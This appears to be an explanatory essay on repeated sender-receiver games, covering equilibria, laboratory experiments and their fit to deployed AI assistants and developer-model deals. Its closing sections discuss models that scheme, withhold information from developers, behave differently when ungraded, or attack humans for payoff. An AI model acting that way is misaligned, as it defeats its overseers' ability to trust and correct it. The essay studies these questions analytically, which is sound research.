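These results assume extensive monitoring. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that most of them still hold if the players see only the actual state, message and action each month, though in some cases under a slightly more permissive test. They do not cover a receiver who never learns the truth or a blind sender. Applying the same test to exact equilibria in two of the earlier examples suggests that renegotiation is a bigger problem there.

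In the three-state game, a patient sender who saw every action could get close to 1 by threatening to withdraw her advice. For a threat to survive renegotiation, the punishment must give her at least v_S and the receiver at most v_R, even if he plays his best reply. Whatever he believes after a message, his three actions offer her the same three expected payoffs as they offer him, in a different order. In any month she can therefore get no more than his best reply would bring him, which in the punishment is at most v_R, so v_S ≤ v_R. The permutation inequality requires v_S ≥ v_R, so the two payoffs must be equal, and neither can exceed 2/3. A sender who cannot see the actions can already get 2/3, so in this game the whole benefit of seeing them came from a threat that both players would want to drop.

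In exact equilibrium, the blind school could earn 0.3 and the employer 0.15. But suppose the two would skip ahead to any later point that both preferred, and consider the point at which the school's prospects are worst. Whatever the graduate's ability, the school can send the message most likely to lead to a hire. If that message leads to a hire with probability h, the school gets 1.3h this month. Its later prospects are no worse than its present ones, so its present prospects are worth at least 1.3h. They are never worth more than 0.3, so h is below one quarter. An employer who only sometimes hires after the most favourable message is at best indifferent about hiring, so he gains nothing that month. His prospects must also be at least as good now as at any later point where the school does better, since otherwise both would skip ahead. He therefore never gains anything from the advice. The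 school can still earn 0.3 by passing enough weak graduates to leave him exactly indifferent.

### Agreeing on a division

Even players who would keep to an agreement first have to find one. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, studied this problem in the laboratory. In each round a computer picked left or right with equal probability. The sender saw the result and recommended a direction, and the receiver chose Left, Middle or Right. The instructions, reproduced in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019), set these payoffs in dollars, the sender's first:

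| State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |

After each round, the sender learned the decision and the receiver learned the true state. The relationship then had a 75 percent chance of continuing, which corresponds to δ = 0.75. Each participant played 20 relationships, always with a new anonymous partner, and the main comparisons use about 460 relationships per treatment.

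Under babbling, the receiver chooses Middle, and the sender and receiver earn (1, 2) per round, with the sender's payoff listed first. When the state is right, their payoffs total $3 whatever the receiver does. So as long as he chooses Left whenever the state is left, they share an average of $4.50 per round and only have to settle how to divide it. If the sender is honest and the receiver always matches the state, they get (1.5, 3). If he instead chooses Middle after hearing "right", they get (2, 2.5). Wilson and Vespa call the sender's extra payment in this second case an *information rent*.

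The rent also makes honesty easier to enforce. Without it, a sender who lies when the state is right gains $3 at once and loses only $0.50 in each later round if babbling follows, so she stays honest only if δ is at least 6/7. With the rent, she gains $2 from the lie and loses $1 in each later round. The receiver could choose Right and get $3 instead of $2, but babbling would then cost him $0.50 a round. Both keep to this arrangement if δ is at least 2/3, so the participants could have sustained it.

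Few of them found it unaided. The table shows behaviour in the last eight relationships, when the participants were experienced.

| | No chat | Sender's plan visible | Payments allowed | Chat beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender honest when the state is right | 26% | 32% | 57% | 80% |
| Receiver chooses Left after "left" | 25% | 30% | 47% | 83% |
| Receiver chooses Left when the state is left | 28% | 35% | 52% | 86% |

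Without chat, the most common response to a recommendation of "left" was Middle, as in a babbling equilibrium. In aggregate, there was no statistically clear difference in behavior between people in ongoing relationships and people who met a new partner every round. Senders in ongoing relationships were, however, more likely to tell the truth after a round in which the receiver had followed their advice or paid the rent. Senders who admitted a bad state in the first round went on to earn about as much as those who had lied.

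These results are surprising because senders in single-round games usually reveal more than equilibrium predicts. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (2025) finds the same pattern when participants write in ordinary language instead of choosing a number.

The failures may have occurred because receivers could not infer a sender's intentions from her behaviour, since an honest sender and a liar say the same thing when the state is left. Wilson and Vespa tested this in a treatment where senders chose a message for each state in advance and receivers saw the whole plan after the round, but it made little difference.

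Chat made a large difference. In the chat treatment, pairs played twelve relationships in silence and could then talk before each of the last eight. Before the chats began, their behaviour matched that of the other group. Two coders read 180 of the conversations and found the information-rent arrangement in about three quarters, while about 7 percent mentioned honest advice that the receiver would fully exploit. Some pairs agreed that the receiver would alternate between Left and Right after hearing "right", which gives each player $2.25 a round. Pairs who mentioned the information rent were about 50 percentage points more likely to reach a fully efficient outcome. This is only a correlation, since the pairs chose what to talk about.

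Only about 7 percent of the conversations that proposed the information rent mentioned a punishment for breaking the agreement. Participants may have taken the punishment for granted or relied on each other's promises. Their usual bargain still fits the theory of renegotiation. Repeating the seller calculation with these payoffs shows that patient players can give the receiver at most $2.70 a round without a threat that both would want to drop. The information rent gives him $2.50, which is within that limit, while fully exploiting the sender's honesty would give him $3. However, the theory applies to very patient players, and δ = 0.75 is well below that level of patience.

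### Forgiving bad signals

Experiments on noisy monitoring have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players act and neither has private information about a state. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compares treatments of the same game in which participants saw each other's past actions exactly, through a noisy public signal, or through noisy private signals. Participants sustained cooperation in all three treatments. With noisy signals, they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which limited the damage from false alarms.

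Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested the idea behind Awaya and Krishna's cross-checks. Pairs chatted for two minutes and then played a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability δ = 0.8. Both players saw two public signals, one of each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one treatment the signals were independent. In the other they were correlated so that they always matched if the players had acted alike, and a mismatch therefore proved that exactly one player had defected. They chose the payoffs so that cooperation was an equilibrium with correlated signals, which required δ ≥ 0.54, but narrowly not with independent signals, which required δ ≥ 0.81.

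Among 136 participants, this made no difference to average cooperation, which was 78 percent with matching signals and 79 percent with independent ones. But an estimated 56 percent of players with matching signals used strategies that responded to a mismatch, most of them by defecting for good, while an estimated 76 percent of those with independent signals always cooperated. When players had cooperated and saw a bad signal about their partner while their own signal was good, they cooperated again 79 percent of the time if the signals were independent, but only 33 percent of the time if the mismatch proved a defection. Cooperation also fell faster over the rounds with matching signals.

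If people advising each other were equally forgiving, breakdowns after false alarms would be rarer than in the equilibria that punish bad signals with babbling. But those equilibria need the punishments to deter cheating, and it is unclear how long forgiveness would last if receivers learned to exploit it. In the experiment, δ was also only just below the threshold for independent signals, and every pair could talk first, which accounted for most of the difference in Wilson and Vespa's games.

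### Starting small

People who are unsure of each other's motives can also build trust gradually. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the sender doesn't know whether the receiver shares her preferences or wants an action that is higher by an amount b. One example is a financial adviser whose client has hidden aims. The game has finitely many periods, each with two equally likely states, and either the sender or the receiver decides how much is at stake in each period. At the end of each period, the sender learns the action and the receiver learns the state.

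A biased receiver has a reason to act as if he were unbiased, because the sender stops informing him once he shows his bias. By acting unbiased, he loses b² times the current stakes but gains another period of good information, which is worth 1/4 of the next period's stakes. If the loss equals the gain, he is willing to mix, and each action in the sender's favour improves his reputation at the right speed to keep her honest. Equality requires the next period's stakes to be 4b² times the current ones, so with b = 1 the stakes quadruple every period.

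Atakan and colleagues consider equilibria in which past play matters only through the receiver's reputation. In the best of these, rising stakes of this kind are the only outcome if the possible bias is large and the receiver's initial reputation is poor. A larger possible bias makes the relationship start smaller and grow faster. The sender does not want to expose a biased receiver at once, because she too would lose from the silence that followed.

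This kind of trust depends on the sender seeing what the receiver does. If she could not, she would learn nothing from a small early decision, so the receiver could not improve his reputation by acting in her favour.

### Hiding the receiver's decisions

None of these experiments compares a sender who sees the receiver's decisions with one who does not. Wilson and Vespa's senders learned every decision, and the prisoner's dilemma experiments varied the quality of signals in games where both players act. Hiding the receiver's decisions from senders in Wilson and Vespa's chat treatment would test this difference directly, as long as senders' earnings were also hidden until the relationship ended.

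For that test, the theory predicts that a receiver who has heard "right" and knows that nobody is watching will choose Right and keep the information rent. A sender who expected this would need a δ of at least 6/7 to stay honest, but δ in the experiment was 3/4. Honesty should therefore fall from 80 percent towards the level without chat. If it stayed high, the participants' promises would be sustaining honesty that, in the theory, depends on monitoring.

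Receivers in Wilson and Vespa's experiment also learned the true state after every round, so they never had to rely on counting messages. These experiments do not test whether people would set quotas, keep to them when that meant acting against their own judgement, or stay honest under them.

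## Where does the two-player repeated model fit a deployed AI system, and where does it fail?

An AI assistant that advises a user resembles the sender in a repeated game, because it often has information the user lacks and the user decides what to do with its answers. The resemblance is weakest where the theory relies on a threat to withhold advice. A deployed assistant has no clear stake in later conversations, and its user can start afresh or switch to a competitor. The company that trains the assistant has that stake, which is why many results about long-lived senders fit the developer better than the model. The model can also be the sender and its developer the receiver, and when the model gives information in return for a promise, the interaction is close to the game with a blind sender.

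Nobody appears to have tested these theorems on a deployed system, and OpenAI does not describe its products in game-theoretic terms. Every comparison between the theorems and those products is therefore an inference.

### What an assistant remembers and sees

A sender can punish a breach only if she remembers it. ChatGPT has had some memory since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version mostly kept what users asked it to keep. A version from April 2025 also drew on past chats, and a system released in June 2026 writes and updates a profile of each user in the background. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports a success rate of 82.8 percent for recalling facts, up from 41.5 percent in 2024.

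A threat would still work with forgetting on that scale. If the sender in the three-state game learned of a breach 82.8 percent of the time, the δ needed to deter the receiver would rise only from 0.86 to 0.88.

The user's control over the memory is a bigger problem. He can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again, and Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* notes that Temporary Chats do not use or create memories. If an assistant gave him worse advice because he had broken an agreement, he could remove the record of the breach or open a chat without it. He would then escape the punishment, so no δ would be high enough to deter him.

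Whether the assistant sees the user's decision depends on the task. Someone who asks in a chat whether to accept a job offer may never report what he did, in which case the assistant is a blind sender. An agent that works inside the user's software sees more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for 25 August describe tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a GitHub pull request changes. They also describe a browser that can work on some websites where the user has signed in.

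However, the user usually knows which of his decisions such an agent can see, and inspections deter only someone who can't predict them. In the three-state game, random audits one month in ten were enough to deter a patient receiver, but if he had known the dates, he would have done what suited him in the other nine months.

The agent must pause for the user's approval before taking some actions. If he can only approve or refuse, he is a receiver with two actions, and even a sender who sees every decision cannot get more than the commitment payoff. If he can also rewrite the task, he has more than two actions, and this result no longer applies.

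Users also differ in how well they can check advice. A programmer who runs suggested code often learns within minutes whether it works, while someone who follows advice about a pension may wait decades. The programmer can catch a false statement directly and needs no quota test. But each user sees only their own results, which may be too few to distinguish occasional honest mistakes from a slight bias.

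### Could an assistant punish its user?

An assistant would carry out a threat for strategic reasons only if it cared about later periods, but its incentives seem to come from elsewhere. OpenAI describes evaluating memory by asking a model about facts from a user's past chats and rewarding it for an answer that uses them correctly. That reward is for a single answer and doesn't depend on what the user does the following month.

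Language models can nevertheless follow punishing strategies. In a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues, language models played repeated two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4, released in 2023, defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once. But that game gave the model explicit payoffs to pursue, which an assistant helping with a tax return doesn't have.

Competition weakens the threat further, because a user who loses one assistant does not fall back on his babbling payoff if another will advise him. In the three-state game, the sender could approach a payoff of 1 by demanding favours from a receiver who would otherwise get 1/3. Suppose a rival would tell the receiver only whether the state is ω₀, which is worth 2/3 to him. He would then grant favours in at most half of the conflict months, and the sender would get at most 2/3. This competition protects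 the user, and it removes the sender's advantage from watching him, since a blind sender can also get 2/3.

### When the user threatens to leave

The user can in turn threaten to stop asking. *Anonymous or personal?* (Gramb and Schottmüller, 2022) studies this threat when the expert gets to know the client over time. Its examples include search engines, doctors and financial advisers, and the model also suits an assistant with memory.

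In each period, one of two options fits the client's needs. The expert's signal identifies this option with probability p, and each recommendation that fits raises p for the next period. One option pays the expert a bonus, and about half the time it is the worse option for the client. The client follows the recommendation, both players see whether it fitted, and the client then stays or leaves.

Suppose he leaves after the first bad recommendation. Without further learning, the expert gives up the bonus whenever it conflicts with good advice if

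(1 − δ)/δ ≤ (4p − 3)/2.

This requires δ ≥ 0.88 if p = 0.82, but only δ ≥ 0.77 if p = 0.9. An expert with a better signal is less likely to lose the client through an honest mistake, so the relationship is worth more to her and she has more reason to protect it. Personalisation therefore gives this client better information and gives the expert stronger incentives.

A more forgiving client can lose when the expert learns. Gramb and Schottmüller give an example with δ = 0.98 where the client leaves only after two bad recommendations in a row. If p stays at 0.85, the expert always advises him honestly, and he averages 0.73 per period. If p rises to 0.95 after the first success, she takes the bonus whenever her last recommendation was good, confident that she can satisfy him next time if she has to. He then averages 0.63, just above the 0.60 he would get by leaving at once. In a third kind of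 equilibrium, where the players respond only to the expert's current precision and the latest result, the client gets exactly his outside option whether or not she learns.

They also ran an experiment with 254 people, in which each relationship had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round. In the control group, p stayed at 0.82. In the other group, it rose by 0.02 with each success, up to 0.90. Experts who could learn gave significantly better advice when the bonus conflicted with it. Their clients earned only slightly more, and the difference was not statistically significant. Clients dismissed experts more often at higher levels of precision, possibly because they took a bad recommendation from a well-informed expert as a sign of greed.

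A Temporary Chat corresponds to the anonymous version of this game. A user can't use the theory to choose between versions unless he knows how the provider earns money and how it expects him to react to bad advice. The provider, rather than the model that writes the answers, collects the bonuses and stands to lose them.

### One model, very many users

A folk theorem for two players assumes that each can affect the other's future, but one user among millions has almost no effect on how a developer trains its model. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) assumes that the people an algorithm advises care only about the present, because the same algorithm serves a large population and a single receiver has little hope of "teaching" it.

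The large number of users also makes some tests more practical. A quota test works well only over long blocks, which in the investment game meant thousands of months. A model that answers 10,000 similar questions a day produces a block of that size in a day, so nobody has to be patient. Individual users could not enforce the quota, since each would act on his own answer. An auditor or the developer could pool the answers and compare, say, the share of investments the model recommends with the share that usually turn out well. The audit would still miss lies that leave the totals unchanged.

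Pooling works only if errors average out across users, and copies of one model often err together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes a test in which groups of nine agents running the same model saw the same random number and then chose where to send their job requests. With a model that the paper calls Sol, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to one resource, A, and completed six jobs each. The other seven groups each sent at most two of their nine requests to A and completed only two to four jobs. If a model misjudges a type of question in a similar way for everyone, adding users does not cancel the error.

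A separate two-player game for each user also leaves out how users affect one another when their agents share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from 2026.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for computing jobs. The table shows how much of the best achievable value the agents obtained.

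| | One shared agent | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages helped there, but not in a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments and could all read shared patient notes. Separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 percent of those cases without direct messages and in 69.5 percent with them.

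Theorists rarely state the basic assumption that the receiver reads the message before acting, but it failed in another setting. Groups ordered food or booked trips through their agents, and one user made a special request. In at least 94 percent of the cases where an order went through, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 percent when the researchers reran the attempts unchanged.

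Conflicts of interest explain only part of these failures. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent of a single shared agent. The patients were still competing for the same appointments. The agents had no long-term relationship to protect, so the experiments do not test whether repetition would have helped.

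### Incentives from training

If an assistant is honest, its training may be the reason. Two studies using Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model show that simple learning algorithms can learn to communicate without any threats.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two algorithms, a sender and a receiver, learn by trial and error. Neither algorithm remembered individual past rounds or gave any weight to future ones. The simulations used six possible states and 101 levels of bias, with 1,000 runs at each level. Most runs ended at or very near an equilibrium of the single-round game. Messages became less informative as the bias grew, and at intermediate levels they were about as informative as in the most or second most informative equilibrium.

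Calvano and colleagues instead pair a learning sender with receivers who always know its current policy and respond optimally. If both sides want the same action, any stable outcome of learning in their baseline case achieves at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. If the sender is biased, its behaviour never settles. In their simulations, it keeps exaggerating in new ways, the receivers keep adjusting, and both sides do better than in the best equilibrium of a single round. So repetition can raise payoffs even if no player tries to influence the future.

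However, this algorithm could not learn to earn the commitment payoff. It tries one message at a time, and receivers don't notice a single experiment, so it never observes how they would respond if it changed its whole policy. A developer might be able to learn this by releasing two versions of a model to different users, waiting for them to adjust, and measuring which policy served its interests better. Both studies use far simpler algorithms than a language model, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their results carry over.

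Training could change the outcome for the used-car dealer, who gained nothing from watching her buyer, burning money or quotas. Suppose she now advises buyers through a model, and its developer trains it to maximise her payoff plus w times the buyer's. Recommending a bad car to a buyer who trusts the model scores 2 − w, and reporting that the car is bad scores 0, so honesty is optimal if w ≥ 2, even in a single round. If a quota also fixes how often the model may recommend a car, any w above 1/2 is enough, because recommending a bad car in place of a good one changes the score by 1 − 2w.

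Scoring errors do less damage here than noise did in a relationship. If the graders misjudge a car's quality with probability e, honesty in a single round requires w(1 − 2e) ≥ 2. A 10 percent error rate therefore raises the minimum w from 2 to 2.5. When players responded to noisy signals by babbling, every false alarm risked destroying something they valued, but a low score in training does not hurt the dealer or the buyer.

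That holds only for random errors. If graders tend to prefer confident recommendations, a larger w makes the model more overconfident. The model may also behave differently when nobody is grading it. The calculation also does not explain why a developer working for the dealer would choose a high w.

### The developer as the long-lived sender

The developer's incentives depend on whether users and customers will trust its later products. It can keep records of conversations across all its users, and it outlasts any one version of its model. It could also threaten to close the account of a user who breaks an agreement, which the model cannot do.

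Training gives the developer part of the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides that commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a rule before learning the state, tells the receiver honestly what the rule is, and then follows it. A developer that trains a model and leaves it unchanged has chosen a rule in advance, and the model will keep following it. But users cannot read the rule from the model, so they have to rely on tests or on what the developer tells them.

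Lin and colleagues argue that a receiver who knows the sender's interests can refuse to listen until she offers him a better rule than the one that suits her best, which makes persuasion a form of bargaining. They used two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to solve such games, and the results agreed with their theory. The models solved problems about advice but did not advise anyone over repeated rounds. A large customer may be able to bargain in this way, but a single user can hardly do so.

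Replacing an assistant with a new version limits what either side can learn from the past. Suppose a user consults an assistant once a week, and each week there is a 1 in 52 chance that a new version replaces it and any understanding between them lapses. Even if he otherwise valued the future as much as the present, his effective δ would be 0.981. That is enough for the basic three-state scheme, which requires 0.857, but not for the scheme with an audit one month in ten, which requires 0.984. A fixed retirement date would be worse for any agreement that rests on threats alone. In Gramb and Schottmüller's model, the expert gives no useful advice if both players know which round is last, because cooperation unravels backwards from that round.

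The table shows what remains of the earlier results if the developer takes the sender's place.

| Earlier result | Possible counterpart for a developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The sender withdraws advice after a breach | Closing an account | The user can go to a competitor |
| Quotas | Audits that pool answers from many users | Copies of a model err together |
| A record of past accuracy | Published tests of each version | A new version may behave differently |
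| A reputation for keeping one's word | A published policy on how models behave | Users rarely see enough answers to check it |
| The client leaves after bad advice | Cancelled subscriptions | Many users can't tell when advice was bad |

The results on records and reputation carry over best because they already assume that no individual receiver can influence the sender's future. Applying them still requires someone to collect evidence on behalf of many users. A model may also withhold information from its developer, which creates a second sender-receiver game between them.

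### Promises from a developer to a model

Several writers have proposed that developers make deals with AI systems whose goals may differ from their own. The model would work safely or disclose what it knows, and in return the developer would give it something it wants, such as computing power for its own use. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on models that are too weak to have a good chance of seizing control but could help prevent later, more dangerous models from doing so.

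In such a deal, the model sends a message and the developer then decides whether to keep its promise. The model may never find out whether it did. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes models as very vulnerable when judging what they are told, because people control so much about their situation. Developers also have practical reasons to deceive them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) aims to let models trust a company when it makes an honest offer. One obstacle it identifies is that people routinely lie to AI systems during testing.

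The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) show how much depends on what the model can observe. The paper uses a standard exchange, which here can stand for a model doing research in return for computing power. If both sides perform, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If the model does the research and the developer doesn't provide the computing power, the developer gets 5 and the model gets 0.

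Suppose the exchange is repeated, and the model stops working once it learns that a payment was missed, which it does with probability p. The developer gains 2 by not paying and risks 2 in every later period, so it pays if

(1 − δ) ≤ δp.

This requires δ ≥ 1/2 if the model always finds out and δ ≥ 0.91 if it finds out one time in ten. If it never finds out, as in the blind sender's problem, no δ is high enough.

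Redwood Research suggests offering more generous terms to a model that doubts it will be paid, to compensate for the risk. In this example, a model that expects payment with probability 1/4 would accept the exchange if its payoff after payment were 4 instead of 3. But if the extra 1 comes out of the developer's share, the model has more reason to doubt the promise, because the developer gains 3 by breaking it and has only 1 per period to lose. The developer then pays only if δ ≥ 3/4 when the model always finds out about a broken promise, and only if δ ≥ 0.97 when it finds out one time in ten.

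Salib and Goldstein raise the same objection to a promise not to delete AI systems or change their goals. In their model of conflict, humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave one another alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A right against deletion makes it less bad for the AIs to submit when humans attack, and with some payoffs this stops the AIs attacking. But whatever the AIs gain from the right, humans lose, so the more generous it is, the less reason the AIs have to believe that humans will honour it. The right can also fail even if the AIs do believe this. For example, if a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount both stops the AIs attacking and leaves humans better off than if they had left the AIs alone.

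Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. If a court made the developer pay damages, the developer's payoff for breaking a promise would fall from 5 to 2, so it would prefer to make the promised payment even in a single exchange. No contract could prevent an all-out conflict, because the winner could abolish the courts. They hope that many small exchanges would make peace worth more to both sides than an attack. At present an AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they assume. The proposal would also have to ensure that a model, or someone acting for it, could detect a missed payment.

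The repeated model also fits poorly when an AI system is asked to reveal its own goals. Whether the system has goals that its developer would reject is nearly fixed, at least until the next round of training, so once it has admitted to them, it has little left to withhold on that subject. Repetition therefore supports deals about ongoing work, such as finding flaws in each new piece of software, better than deals about a single confession. The developer also may not believe a confession. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a model might be unable to prove that it is misaligned, and suggests paying something for the admission and more for convincing evidence.

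The timing of the payment matters for similar reasons. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, develops a scheme suggested by the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which AI systems would promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would compensate them later, after verifying that they had complied. In the theory of repeated games, delay does little harm if the evidence of a breach arrives while the players are still dealing with each other. A model that is out of use before its payment falls due can't respond to a breach. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, so that the model doesn't have to trust a long-term promise.

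Later models could still respond on an earlier model's behalf. A developer that deals with one model after another resembles the seller who meets a new buyer every month, except that the developer's messages are promises. If each model could read a reliable record of how the developer had treated earlier ones, a developer that broke a promise would lose the cooperation of later models. But the developer largely controls what its models read, so an outside body would probably have to keep the record and give the models a way to check that it is genuine.

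All of these deals assume that a model's preferences are stable enough for a promise to appeal to them. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are, if at all. The theorems also take each player's payoffs as fixed, but a developer can change a model's preferences through further training, including the preferences that led it to accept the deal.
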